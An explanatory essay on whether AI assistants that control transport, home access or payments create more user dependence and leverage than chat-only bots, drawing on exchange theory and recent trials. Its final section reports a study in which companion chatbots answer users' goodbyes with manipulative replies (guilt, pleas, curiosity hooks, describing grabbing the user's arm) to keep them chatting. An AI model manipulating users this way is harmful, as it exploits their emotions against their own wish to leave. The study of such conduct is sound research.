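# Whether AI that controls transport, home access or money creates stronger dependence than a chatbot

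## The question and the systems that raise it

Companies now sell AI assistants that chat with people and also operate things those people need, such as a car, a front door or a means of payment. People can grow fond of a chatbot, and they can also come to rely on a machine that doesn't talk. The question is whether the same friendliness makes users more dependent on an assistant that does both than on a chatbot. If it does, the deployer, meaning the company that puts the assistant into use, has to decide what limits to set.

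That hold is called leverage, meaning roughly the greatest burden a person would accept rather than lose the system. Leverage matters even if the assistant has no goals of its own, because its deployer, or anyone else who directs it, can exploit the user's reluctance to leave, for instance by raising the price.

Suppose Ana cannot drive, and one friendly AI assistant books her car and unlocks it when it arrives, opens her front door and pays her bills. It also chats with her in the evenings and remembers what she said the week before. Her neighbour, who is equally fond of her assistant, uses the same model as a chat-only AI, one that converses and operates nothing else the user needs. If both services stop one morning, both women lose some company, but Ana also loses her transport, her usual way into the house and the payment of her bills until she arranges something else. How badly off she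 is depends on what else she could use, such as a taxi firm, a spare key or her bank's own app.

So Ana clearly loses more things. It is harder to tell whether her fondness and her reliance also strengthen each other. She might put up with a poor car service because switching would mean giving up an assistant she likes, or forgive a manipulative remark because the same assistant opens her door. Or the two might not affect each other, in which case Ana has only the same attachment as her neighbour plus an ordinary customer's dependence on a supplier.

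### A body, control over access, and a relationship

Ana's assistant differs from simple software in three ways, which people often conflate when they talk about "embodied AI". It has a body, the car, through which it senses and acts in the physical world. It has access control, meaning it can grant, delay or refuse her use of something she needs. It also has a relationship with her, a history of friendly conversation that can produce attachment. Attachment is an emotional bond that shows in distress at separation and a wish to return. Products from 2025 and 2026 combine these three features in quite different ways.

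| Product | Body | Access control | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, a companion chatbot | No | No | Yes |
| Familiar, a plush companion robot (prototype) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alexa+ on a phone, booking and buying | No | Yes, over rides and purchases | Possible; it chats in a personality the user picks |
| Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE robotaxi | Yes | Yes, over the ride | No; it has no conversational assistant |
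| A Tesla with the Grok assistant | Yes | Slight; navigation, cabin settings, food orders | Possible; it chats with the driver |

Some entries in the table are less certain than they look. The relationship column describes what the maker has built, which may not match how users feel. Banino (2026), in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot*, notes that owners of robot vacuum cleaners have named, decorated and even mourned them when they stopped working. A regular passenger could presumably grow fond of a silent robotaxi too. Entries in the body column can also depend on how a system is used. Alexa+, Amazon's conversational assistant, has no body when someone uses it on a phone to order groceries, but once the same person connects it to a camera and a door lock, it senses and acts in the physical world, though only at one doorway.

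Even so, the separation matters for interpreting evidence. Comparing Ana with her neighbour changes two things at once, because Ana's assistant both has a machine and controls what she needs. If Ana turned out to be more dependent, the comparison would not show whether the machine or the control was the cause, and a deployer who wanted to reduce her dependence would not know which to change.

### What assistants can grant or refuse today

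Grok in Tesla cars shows how quickly a chatbot can gain controls. IT之家's *特斯拉车载AI助手Grok将登陆全欧洲，并进入更多亚洲国家* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, traces the changes. When Grok first appeared in Teslas in summer 2025, it was mainly a chatbot that answered general questions and told jokes and stories. Tesla later let drivers use it to set a destination or add a stop. The summer 2026 update extended it to phone calls, music, air conditioning and the glovebox. Agarwal's *Tesla’s Summer Update adds smarter Grok, personalized navigation, and Caraoke scoring* (2026) also lists phone calls among the additions. By September, according to The News International's *Tesla adds Grok AI assistant to cars for hands-free tasks* (2026), SuperGrok Heavy subscribers could order coffee and restaurant deliveries by voice from the car.

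None of these functions lets Grok decide whether the owner may use the car, so a driver who quarrels with the assistant can still drive. Tesla's planned voice control of the self-driving software would come closer to Ana's case, because a driver could tell Grok to pull over or change lanes. In July 2026, IT之家 reported that this feature was still in development and that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, hoped for a release in the autumn.

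Waymo's robotaxis have no human driver, so its system controls the journey itself, which is more basic than the glovebox. *Waymo launches new Ojai electric vans in Los Angeles* (Garcia, 2026) reports that the company's Jaguar I-PACE cars still operate in that city alongside a newer electric van, the Ojai. By August 2026 the Ojai was open to all riders in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities* (Washenko, 2026). *Waymo adds Google's Gemini AI assistant and new UI to Ojai robotaxi* (Electrek, 2026) notes that the van is also the first Waymo vehicle with a conversational assistant, so the older Jaguar can serve in the table as the robotaxi without a relationship.

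Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) describes Gemini as entirely independent of the Ojai's driving system and inactive until a passenger presses its icon. A passenger can have it change the temperature, explain a monument outside the window or find a coffee shop. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) adds that a passenger can ask Gemini to have the van pull over, but that it has no other control over the van's movement or route. The Ojai has a body, control over a ride and a friendly voice, but Gemini, which provides the voice, can't grant or withhold the ride. It would therefore be a mistake to put the van in the same class as Ana's assistant because they share these features.

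Front doors have had voice control for longer. According to Amazon's developer documentation, last modified in September 2026, Alexa can lock and unlock a compatible door, but unlocking stays off until the user enables it. *How to unlock the Smart Lock R20*, a support page from the lock maker eufy, describes a further check in which the user sets a four-digit PIN and Alexa opens the door only after hearing it. When Amazon introduced the feature in 2018, Consumer Reports found that three wrong PINs would disable it.

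Alexa's power to refuse entry is real but narrow. The refusal follows a PIN rule that the householder has accepted, and does not depend on any assessment of the householder. There are usually other ways in. *Ring unveils first-ever smart lock with 4 unlocking methods* (Wilmot, 2026) describes a $249 lock from Ring, Amazon's home-security brand, that will open by fingerprint, keypad, app or Alexa and goes on sale in the United States in 2027. Its owner could enjoy talking to Alexa without needing it to get indoors.

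Alexa+ can also greet visitors through a Ring doorbell, take messages and tell couriers where to leave parcels. Amazon keeps these conversations separate from the home's controls, so a stranger should not be able to persuade the assistant to open the door.

AI assistants combine conversation and action most closely when they spend money. Amazon's feature list for Alexa+ includes ordering groceries, booking an Uber, reserving a table, and tracking a product's price and buying it when the price drops. Mehrotra (2026), in *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*, reports that Amazon Wallet also adds instant voice checkout for bookings. The same assistant holds open-ended conversations, remembers personal details and offers a choice of personality styles, including "Sweet" and "Sassy". A user who mentions passing a difficult exam can expect it to celebrate. Amazon disables voice purchasing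 on children's profiles.

These systems can be unreliable. When a Consumer Reports tester tried Alexa+, it booked an Italian restaurant but got both the home address and the destination wrong when ordering an Uber. For Ana, a wrong address could mean a missed hospital appointment, but it would also give her good reason to replace the assistant. Unreliability harms people who already depend on a system, but it can also keep people from becoming dependent on it.

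Alexa+ is the nearest thing on the market to Ana's assistant. It talks, remembers, orders rides, buys things and, with a compatible lock and the correct PIN, unlocks the door. Ana's fictional assistant does somewhat more, since Amazon's feature list does not include paying household bills, and booking an Uber gives far less control than unlocking a car. But Ana and her neighbour could already be using the same underlying model in real life. *Amazon’s Next-Gen Voice Assistant*, an account of the 2025 launch, explains that Alexa+ routes each request to one of several language models, including Amazon's own Nova and Anthropic's Claude, which many people use purely as a chatbot. Amazon designed the assistant's personality to be "empathetic", among other qualities.

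Robots in the home so far control much less. A robot vacuum cleaner can do little worse than leave the floor dirty. The voice assistant Alexa+ can already operate some of these machines, but a broom remains a cheap alternative. More capable robots are on the way. By 2025, robots had unpacked groceries with little prior context, but such demonstrations are still some way from a robot that a household relies on for its meals.

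The Familiar is a furry robot designed only for companionship. Colin Angle, who used to run the vacuum-cleaner company iRobot, unveiled the prototype in May 2026, and its makers expect to start selling it in 2027. Banino describes a robot that learns the routines and moods of the people it lives with. It might nuzzle someone who seems stressed, or encourage someone who has sat still for too long to go outside. Nothing in the description gives it control over home access, transport or money. Co-founder Ira Renfrew says the company has no business model that profits from time spent with the robot, and describes success as being "more connected to your life, not more attached to the machine". This is a stated intention for a product not yet on sale, and owners may become attached to the robot whatever the company intends.

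Carmakers have started to market a relationship with the car as well as the car itself. According to InsideEVs' *Send Help*, BMW markets its assistant as a companion, and Mercedes-Benz lets drivers name theirs. The article also describes a woman who filmed her husband chatting to his Tesla as though to a close friend. One clip is little evidence of how common this is, but it shows that a person can treat a machine socially even when its main job is transport.

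### Dependence as a predicted risk

AI policy researchers already list this kind of dependence as a risk. In *Embodied AI*, Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) classify the risks of AI systems that act in the physical world as physical, informational, economic or social. Among the social risks, they write that constant access to such systems "could foster dangerous human dependence or romantic attachment". They add that a physical presence and human-like features "may significantly amplify" the dependency researchers have observed with conversational AI. People who fall in love with a machine, they write, may be distraught when its maker alters it or resets its memory.

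Under economic risks, Perlo and colleagues describe a different kind of dependence, one that doesn't involve affection. They suggest that consumers may come to depend on the owners of embodied AI for goods and services, because machines will supply these so much more productively. They also point out, in a passage on changes to society at large, that people who leave navigation to GPS can lose their own ability to find their way. This matters for Ana too, because losing a skill would leave her with one fewer alternative.

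The taxonomy covers both halves of Ana's situation, but separately. The social passage links a relationship to a physical body, while the economic passage is about supply and would apply equally to a machine that never spoke. Neither covers a machine that a person is fond of and also relies on for rides. The paper's survey of American, British and European policy found a significant lack of rules on human attachment to conventional robots, self-driving cars and virtual agents, so a deployer would find little guidance there either.

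The words "could" and "may" in these passages should be taken literally. Perlo and colleagues set out to map risks and gaps in policy. They ran no experiment and do not estimate how much a body adds to dependence. Their statement is good evidence that informed people consider the risk plausible, but it doesn't show how large the risk is.

An experiment with four groups could test the effects of a relationship and access control together. Half the participants would use a warm, chatty assistant for some months, and half a businesslike one. Within each half, some would get their rides or open their front door through the assistant, while the others would only talk to it. The researchers would then measure how much each person would give up to keep it. If warmth increased that amount equally whether or not the assistant controlled access, Ana's two ties would simply add up, but if it had a larger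 effect among people who needed the assistant to get home, the ties would be strengthening each other. Perlo and colleagues do not include such a comparison in their discussion of dependence, though one may exist elsewhere.

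## Dependence and leverage, and how to measure them

Dependence can be practical or emotional, and a person can have either without the other. *The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of relationships between people and AI assistants, lists the two as separate risks. Users are emotionally dependent on an assistant when they find it very hard to part with, and materially dependent when leaving it would mean losing something practical. One example in the paper is a visually impaired user who turns down a healthcare programme that would help with getting around the city, because an AI assistant already does this and seems likely to continue. The user may feel no affection for the assistant but would still struggle if its developer withdrew it.

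Need-based dependence is how much worse off a person would be in practical terms if the system stopped serving them, given their alternatives. Attachment is emotional dependence on the system. If Ana's assistant stopped working, missing a hospital appointment would reflect her need-based dependence, while sadness at losing the evening conversations would reflect her attachment.

Reliance, habit and addiction also differ from dependence. People rely on a system when they count on it for some task. Manzini and colleagues point out that many people would struggle to find an unfamiliar address without a navigation app. But someone with two such apps on their phone loses almost nothing when one fails. A habit is something a person does by default after many repetitions. Ana might ask her assistant about the weather every morning when she could just as easily look out of the window. Addiction involves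 compulsive use that continues despite harm, whereas Ana could depend heavily on her car service even if she uses it twice a week and feels no urge to use it more.

*Emotional Reliance on AI*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, cites research in which some Replika users felt obliged to look after the chatbot or appease it, as though it had needs of its own. People addicted to other technologies don't typically take on that caring role, so attachment to a chatbot can differ from addiction even though both may keep someone chatting late into the night.

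### Wanting something and getting it elsewhere

The standard account of dependence comes from sociology. *Power-Dependence Relations* (Emerson, 1962) states that A's dependence on B rises the more A wants what B supplies, and falls the more available it is elsewhere. The cost of the alternative also matters. If B provides rides, a taxi firm that charges double B's price reduces A's dependence less than one that charges the same as B.

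Emerson equated A's dependence on B with B's power over A, which he defined as the amount of A's resistance that B could overcome. B has this power even without using it. If Ana's deployer never raises its price or asks her for anything unwelcome, an observer would see only a satisfied customer. The deployer's power would become visible only if it demanded something she would otherwise refuse.

Emerson also put no limit on the kinds of demands a person could make of someone who depends on them. He suggested that someone who depends on another person for love and respect might follow them into crime. In the same way, a company could use Ana's need for a car to make her accept advertising in her evening conversations, or use her fondness for those conversations to sell her a more expensive car service. A measure of her dependence should therefore include both her practical and emotional ties.

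Each side usually depends on the other, so Emerson measured a power advantage by subtracting one side's power from the other's. The company depends on Ana for her subscription, but if it has a million customers, losing her will hardly affect it. Customers who acted together would matter more to it. Emerson thought an imbalance could also shrink if the weaker party came to want the benefit less or found other sources, or if the stronger party came to value the relationship more. Getting used to the demands does not reduce the imbalance. If Ana stops minding the advertisements, she is still just as exposed to the next demand.

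A person's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether they would be worse off if they left. In 1959 the social psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley explained why by distinguishing two standards of comparison. A person's comparison level is what they have come to expect from relationships in general. Their comparison level for alternatives is what the best available alternative would give them. According to Schaefer and Kornienko's summary in *Comparison processes in social exchange networks*, the general level determines satisfaction, while the comparison with alternatives affects commitment. Ana may find her car service poor by the standards she is used to but keep it because the local taxis are worse.

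*Exchange and Power in Social Life* (Blau, 1964) lists four ways in which someone who needs a benefit can avoid submitting to its supplier. They can offer something the supplier wants in return, get the benefit elsewhere, take it by force, or do without it. Ana's subscription is too small to bargain with, so her best option is another supplier. Blau counted the state's lawful coercion as force, so a regulation requiring the company to keep opening her door would qualify. She could do without some car trips, but she could hardly do without access to her house.

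Blau added that a supplier has this power only over people it already serves. An employer can threaten to stop a worker's salary, while rival employers can only offer a better one. By the same logic, the option of ordering coffee through Grok gives Tesla no such power over an owner who never uses it.

### What people have already put in

Satisfaction and alternatives do not fully explain why people stay. Some remain in an unhappy relationship even when a better one is available. The psychologist Caryl Rusbult's explanation was that they have already put a great deal into it. Her investment model, which Rusbult (1980), in *Commitment and Satisfaction in Romantic Associations*, tested on students, has a simple form:

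commitment = value of the relationship + investments − value of the best alternative

Investments are things a person would lose by leaving a relationship. Some go directly into the relationship, such as time, money and confidences. Others start outside it and become connected to it later. Rusbult gives the example of a person who believes they would also lose their home in a break-up. Similarly, Ana would lose her usual way through the front door if she left her assistant.

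Rusbult surveyed 111 students about their relationships. Satisfaction alone predicted commitment with a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be perfect, and adding alternatives and investments raised it to 0.78. *The Investment Model of Commitment Processes* (Rusbult, Agnew and Arriaga, 2011) describes later applications to friendships, jobs and sport, and to women in a shelter who had violent partners.

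Chatbot users also make investments, such as the effort of teaching a companion chatbot about themselves. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, reports that users who had put in more of this effort were more likely to feel that the chatbot belonged to them. Users who felt this way also tended to have a deeper bond with it and to keep or upgrade a paid subscription. The effort may have created the bond, but people who were already fond of their chatbot may also have put in more effort.

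A highly committed person may be happy to stay or may be stuck. In *Running on empty*, Tan, Arriaga and Agnew (2018) developed the Nonvoluntary Dependence Scale, a questionnaire to measure how stuck people are. Across three studies, scores were associated with commitment, investments and alternatives, but not with satisfaction. Scores also differed between people in aggressive and non-aggressive relationships, even though the two groups were equally committed. So a company that asked Ana only whether she was satisfied, or only whether she planned to stay, could think she was loyal when she was trapped.

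### Leverage as a sum

Leverage, the largest cost a person would bear rather than lose the system, has three parts:

leverage = practical loss compared with the best alternative + switching costs + pain of losing the relationship

Switching costs are the money, time, data or effort a person gives up to move to another supplier, and they can grow the longer the person stays. The sum resembles Rusbult's formula, except that it separates practical from emotional value and puts everything in the same unit.

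In an invented example, Ana's car, door and payment services are worth $600 a month to her, after what she pays for them. The best mix of taxis, a spare key and her bank's own app would be worth $400 a month, so her practical loss from leaving would be $200 a month. Switching would also cost her $600 in fees and lost time, or $50 a month spread over a year. If the service never spoke, the company could therefore charge her up to $250 a month more before she would be better off leaving.

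Suppose Ana would also pay $30 a month to keep the evening conversations. Her neighbour, who uses the same model only to chat, would pay the same and could replace its practical help for free, so the leverage over the neighbour is $30. If Ana's practical and emotional ties simply add up, the leverage over her is $280.

A large figure does not mean the company is treating Ana badly. Of the $280, $200 reflects how much better the service is than her alternatives. The leverage would fall if the local taxis improved, but it would also fall if her service got worse, which would not help her.

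Leverage also depends on what Ana believes. If she wrongly thinks that no taxi firm serves her street, she may put up with far more than $280, although her real alternatives have not changed. Because leverage is about what she would accept, a mistake about her alternatives can change it without changing her need-based dependence, which is about her actual situation.

### Three awkward cases

Some people seem dependent by one definition but not by another. The table shows the sum for three such people, again with invented monthly figures.

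| Person | Practical loss | Switching costs | Pain of losing the relationship | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devoted chatbot user with a free, equally useful alternative | $0 | $0 | $120 | $120 |
| Commuter who dislikes the only bus company | $180 | $0 | $0 | $180 |
| Householder who would miss her assistant but has a spare key | $5 | $0 | $30 | $35 |

The chatbot user has no need-based dependence, because leaving would cause no practical loss. The company still has more leverage over this user than over Ana's neighbour, and all of that leverage comes from attachment. One could object that companionship is also a need, and Manzini and colleagues count love and companionship among basic human needs. For a very lonely person, practical and emotional loss are hard to separate. The sum still works as long as the loss of companionship is counted in only one of its parts.

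The commuter has no attachment to the bus company, yet it could raise fares a long way before losing her. If a second company opened an equally good route at the same price, the first would lose this leverage, even if her dislike of it hadn't changed. Her case fits the results from the Nonvoluntary Dependence Scale, where being stuck had no association with satisfaction.

The householder's assistant can open her door or refuse to, so it has access control. But she has a key in her bag, so a refusal would cause her little trouble. Access control creates need-based dependence only when the alternatives are poor, and how good an alternative is can depend on the time of day. A spare key at her sister's house across town is a decent alternative over a month but of little use at midnight in the rain. A monthly average of leverage can therefore hide brief periods when it is very high.

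### Adding up or reinforcing

Ana depends more than her neighbour almost by definition, because she has everything her neighbour has, plus services that she needs. She would have the same ties if one company supplied a car, lock and payment service that don't talk and another supplied the chatbot. Bundling them still matters, because one company then holds the whole $280, whereas separate suppliers would hold $250 and $30.

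Reinforcement is any amount above $280. If Ana would put up with $340 a month rather than lose her assistant, reinforcement accounts for $60 of that. The same friendliness would then give the company $90 of leverage over Ana, compared with $30 over her neighbour. The total could also be less than $280, for instance if late cars made Ana like the assistant less.

We therefore don't yet know whether the same amount of relationship-building yields more leverage when the AI also controls access. The answer would affect what a deployer should do. If the ties only add up, removing all the warmth from Ana's assistant would reduce the leverage by $30, and giving her a better alternative to the car could easily reduce it by more. If the ties reinforce each other, as in the example, removing the warmth would reduce it by $90.

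Emerson's rule leaves open whether Ana's dependence for company and her dependence for transport reinforce each other or simply add up. He wrote that exactly how wanting and availability combine is an empirical question. Even if they multiply, her wish for company would be multiplied by the scarcity of other company, and her need for transport separately by the scarcity of taxis, and the two results could still be added. They would reinforce each other only if something linked them, for example if fondness for the assistant made the taxi firm seem worse.

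The investment model assumes that dependence comes from the "additive effects" of wanting to stay, having invested, and having no good alternative (Rusbult, Martz and Agnew, *The Investment Model Scale*, 1998). The closest thing to a test of whether these effects add up is an experiment in Rusbult's 1980 paper. She asked 171 students to imagine being a character whose partner had moved away and who had just met someone new. The stories varied how far away the partner lived, how appealing the newcomer was, and what the character had invested. Some characters had dated their partner for a month and some for a year. Others had dated for a year and also worked for the partner's father, in a job they would feel compelled to quit if they started seeing the newcomer.

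The job resembles Ana's car service because the character needs it and would lose it along with the relationship. Commitment was higher after a year than after a month, higher when the job was at stake, and lower when the newcomer was appealing. Rusbult found no significant interactions, meaning no clear sign that any of these factors mattered more in combination with another, which is consistent with their effects simply adding together.

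The experiment is weak evidence about Ana, though. Every character with a job at stake had also been dating for a year, so the experiment could not show what effect the job would have had without an established relationship. The partner's distance was the only factor that changed how rewarding the relationship was, and its effect on commitment was too small to be significant. With about 14 students for each version of the story, the experiment could also have missed a moderate interaction. And the students reported how committed they would feel in an imagined romance, which differs from what they would give up to keep a service.

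Other findings about couples give some reason to expect that fondness and practical need do more than add together. Committed people tend to play down attractive alternatives, as Rusbult and colleagues note. If Ana did the same with taxi firms, her fondness for the assistant would increase the practical loss she expected from leaving. Need might also increase fondness. Wieselquist, Rusbult and colleagues (1999) followed couples over time in two studies and found support for a cycle in which dependence promotes commitment, commitment leads people to make sacrifices for their partner, and the partner responds with greater trust. An assistant that brings Ana home every night might earn her trust in a similar way, but the partners in these studies earned trust by appearing to put the relationship ahead of their own interests, and unlocking a car as a paid service involves no obvious sacrifice.

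To measure reinforcement directly, researchers would need the four groups described earlier, who have a warm or a businesslike assistant, with or without access control. Questionnaires about commitment would not be enough because, as Emerson insisted, a measure of power has to refer to changes in what people do when someone makes a demand of them. Researchers could, for example, find the smallest payment each person would accept to give up the assistant. They would then calculate how much warmth adds to that payment among people with access control, and subtract how much it adds among people without it. In the example, warmth adds $90 in Ana's situation and $30 in her neighbour's, so reinforcement is $60.

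The length of the break would matter, because someone who gives up an assistant for a month, knowing it will come back, has no reason to move their accounts elsewhere and does not lose the relationship for good. A short trial would therefore measure most of the practical loss but little of the burden of switching services or the pain of losing the assistant permanently, and it could miss reinforcement that works through either.

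## Attachment to an AI that only talks

Ana's neighbour, whose assistant only talks, is the baseline for judging Ana's dependence. The $30 a month the neighbour would pay to keep her conversations is an invented figure. But researchers have measured in trials how attached people become to a chatbot that controls nothing they need, and whether a friendlier chatbot makes them more attached.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) report two trials with a total of 3,534 British adults. In one, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people talked to it in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

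### Setting the strength of friendliness

The chatbot ran on Llama 3.1, an openly available language model from Meta. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which pass through many layers of calculation before the model produces its next word. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which the researchers add to the activations at one of these layers:

new activations = original activations + λ × steering vector

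The multiplier λ sets how "relationship-seeking" the model is. At zero, the model behaves as usual. At positive values, it jokes, simulates emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own and shows a personal interest in the user. At negative values, it becomes cold and formal.

To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues used almost 16,000 training examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding reply more likely. The trials used five values of λ, from −1 to +1. A separate test with 297 people confirmed that the chatbot seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose, while its replies remained about as coherent.

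The researchers steered the model rather than simply instructing it to be friendly, because users can undo an instruction by asking for a different manner. In simulated conversations where the user did this, the scores of instructed models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale, compared with less than a quarter of a point for the steered model. The researchers could therefore be fairly sure that each participant received the intended level of friendliness for the whole month.

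### Wanting it more while liking it less

Every Friday, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad that the week's conversations were over. This measure of separation distress was 6.04 points higher among people with a relationship-seeking chatbot than among those with a relationship-avoiding one. Perceived understanding, the sense of connection with a chatbot that understood them, was 10.34 points higher. Reliance, which combined wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot between sessions and acting on what it had told them, was 2.71 points higher.

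These differences are modest on a 100-point scale, and the comparison is with a deliberately cold chatbot. Attachment peaked at a moderate strength (λ = +0.5) and was lower at full strength. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 other AI models on the same behaviour and found that the typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28. An ordinary assistant was therefore already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment, and a deployer who kept making it friendlier would eventually weaken users' attachment.

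Participants rated the friendlier chatbots 11 points more engaging than the colder ones after the first conversation, and only 4 points more after the twentieth. But over the same month, separation distress rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the friendlier ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues also estimated how much each person's wanting and liking of the AI changed over time. Among all participants, including those with a relationship-avoiding chatbot, 23.0% wanted the AI more over time while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency may be forming. They would expect one extra case for every 23 people who had a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one, an increase of about four percentage points. They would expect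 one extra case for every 11 people if the relationship-seeking chatbot also discussed emotional topics while the relationship-avoiding one discussed politics.

The 23% figure includes users whose sadness rose only a little while their enjoyment fell only a little, because the classification uses the direction of each trend and ignores its size. It therefore doesn't show that 23% of users were becoming addicted. By far the largest group, at 45.2%, both liked and wanted the chatbot more over time.

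Using a friendlier chatbot for four weeks had no detectable benefit for psychosocial health, measured by depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social contact. People felt somewhat better straight after a conversation, but that effect shrank over the month. A friendlier chatbot could therefore make leaving more painful without doing the user any lasting good.

At the end of the trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra pay, yet 44% did. Participants' odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to the chatbot only once, although the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two trials. On average, people with friendlier chatbots were no more likely to say goodbye than people with colder ones. Friendliness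 clearly changed the feelings people reported, but its effect on whether they said goodbye was less consistent.

### After the payments stop

Kirk and colleagues paid their participants, who had a reason to continue even if the chatbot bored them. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, also checked what people did after the payments ended. They randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. By the end, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the reported effect on their relationships.

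Four weeks later, 65 people from each group answered another survey. Of the chatbot users, 14 (22%) had kept using Replika after the trial, and six were still using it when surveyed. Of the players, 40 (62%) had kept playing the word games, and 26 were still playing.

Attachment includes a wish to return, so this is evidence that most people do not become attached to a companion chatbot within three weeks. Habit could explain some of the difference, since a person can do a crossword every morning without being sad to lose it. The participants also had not sought a companion, and the researchers had asked them not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have kept the relationship shallow.

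Some people may be more susceptible than the averages suggest. Participants who most wanted company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. They generally said these effects were helpful. Guingrich and Graziano also discuss a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues (2025), in which people who regularly used chatbots for emotional conversations became more attached to them but not more dependent on them.

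### Why heavy users do worse

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or anything they liked. They then measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

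The latest version of the paper reports no significant effects from any of these conditions. Earlier accounts of the trial highlighted a small fall in loneliness across all the groups. But as Guingrich and Graziano point out, everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the fall may have reflected a general trend unrelated to ChatGPT.

People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This does not show that the extra use harmed them, because the researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic but not the amount of use. If a participant's partner left in the second week, for example, the break-up might make him lonelier and also lead him to talk to ChatGPT for an hour every night. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start would not solve this problem, because the break-up happened later. To find out whether heavy use does harm, researchers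 would need to randomly assign the amount of use as well.

Longer studies can suggest whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first, although their participants also choose how much they use a chatbot. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes research that followed people in four countries for a year. Those who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people whose use had increased then tended to report more isolation. Loneliness and chatbot use may therefore increase each other.

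*Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained use of AI for companionship to lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Its researchers surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 of the 439, about a quarter, had stopped using chatbots altogether. The share could be quite different among the 743 who did not reply.

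### Drifting into emotional reliance

Ana's neighbour may not have been looking for a companion. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue from a review of recent research that emotional reliance on AI commonly begins with an ordinary task. Someone might ask for help with a tense email, mention being angry with a colleague and receive a sympathetic reply. If the reply helps, they are more likely to bring the next problem to the AI. Shi and colleagues call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make the same choice more likely later and switching harder.

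Their most direct evidence comes from the same 981 people Fang and colleagues studied. At the start and end of the trial, participants said whether they preferred to discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, preference for AI rose by 11.6% and preference for humans fell by 10.3%. People who could discuss anything also shifted towards AI, while those who kept to impersonal topics hardly changed.

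Topics were assigned at random, so this result is better evidence of cause than the poor outcomes of heavy users. It is also compatible with the finding of no significant effects, since preference for a human or an AI was not one of the four outcomes that Fang and colleagues analysed. But the result concerns only stated preferences, and people may have kept confiding in their friends just as often.

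If people confided in their friends less, those friendships could weaken. People would then have fewer alternatives to the chatbot, and its maker would gain leverage over them without controlling their transport or home access.

### Emotional appeals when users say goodbye

A company can also try to make leaving harder. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond to a goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, the language model GPT-4o played a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said it was time to go.

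On five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies met the researchers' definition of emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies. The definition was broad, covering both suggestions that the user was leaving too soon, which a human friend might also make, and descriptions of physically holding the user back.

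The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then had to say goodbye. They received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

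| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time spent | Extra messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the chatbot has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
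| Plea that the chatbot needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The hint worked best, mainly by making people curious, and it did not make them significantly more likely to want to quit. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after a manipulative reply. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time or messages. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that had continued, and in these about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave.

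In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need much of a relationship. Delaying someone by a minute or so is also not the same as keeping them as a customer for another month. Users can also learn to resist. In a 2026 summary of this research, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard reports that curiosity is less likely to keep people in the conversation when they perceive that the chatbot is trying to manipulate them.

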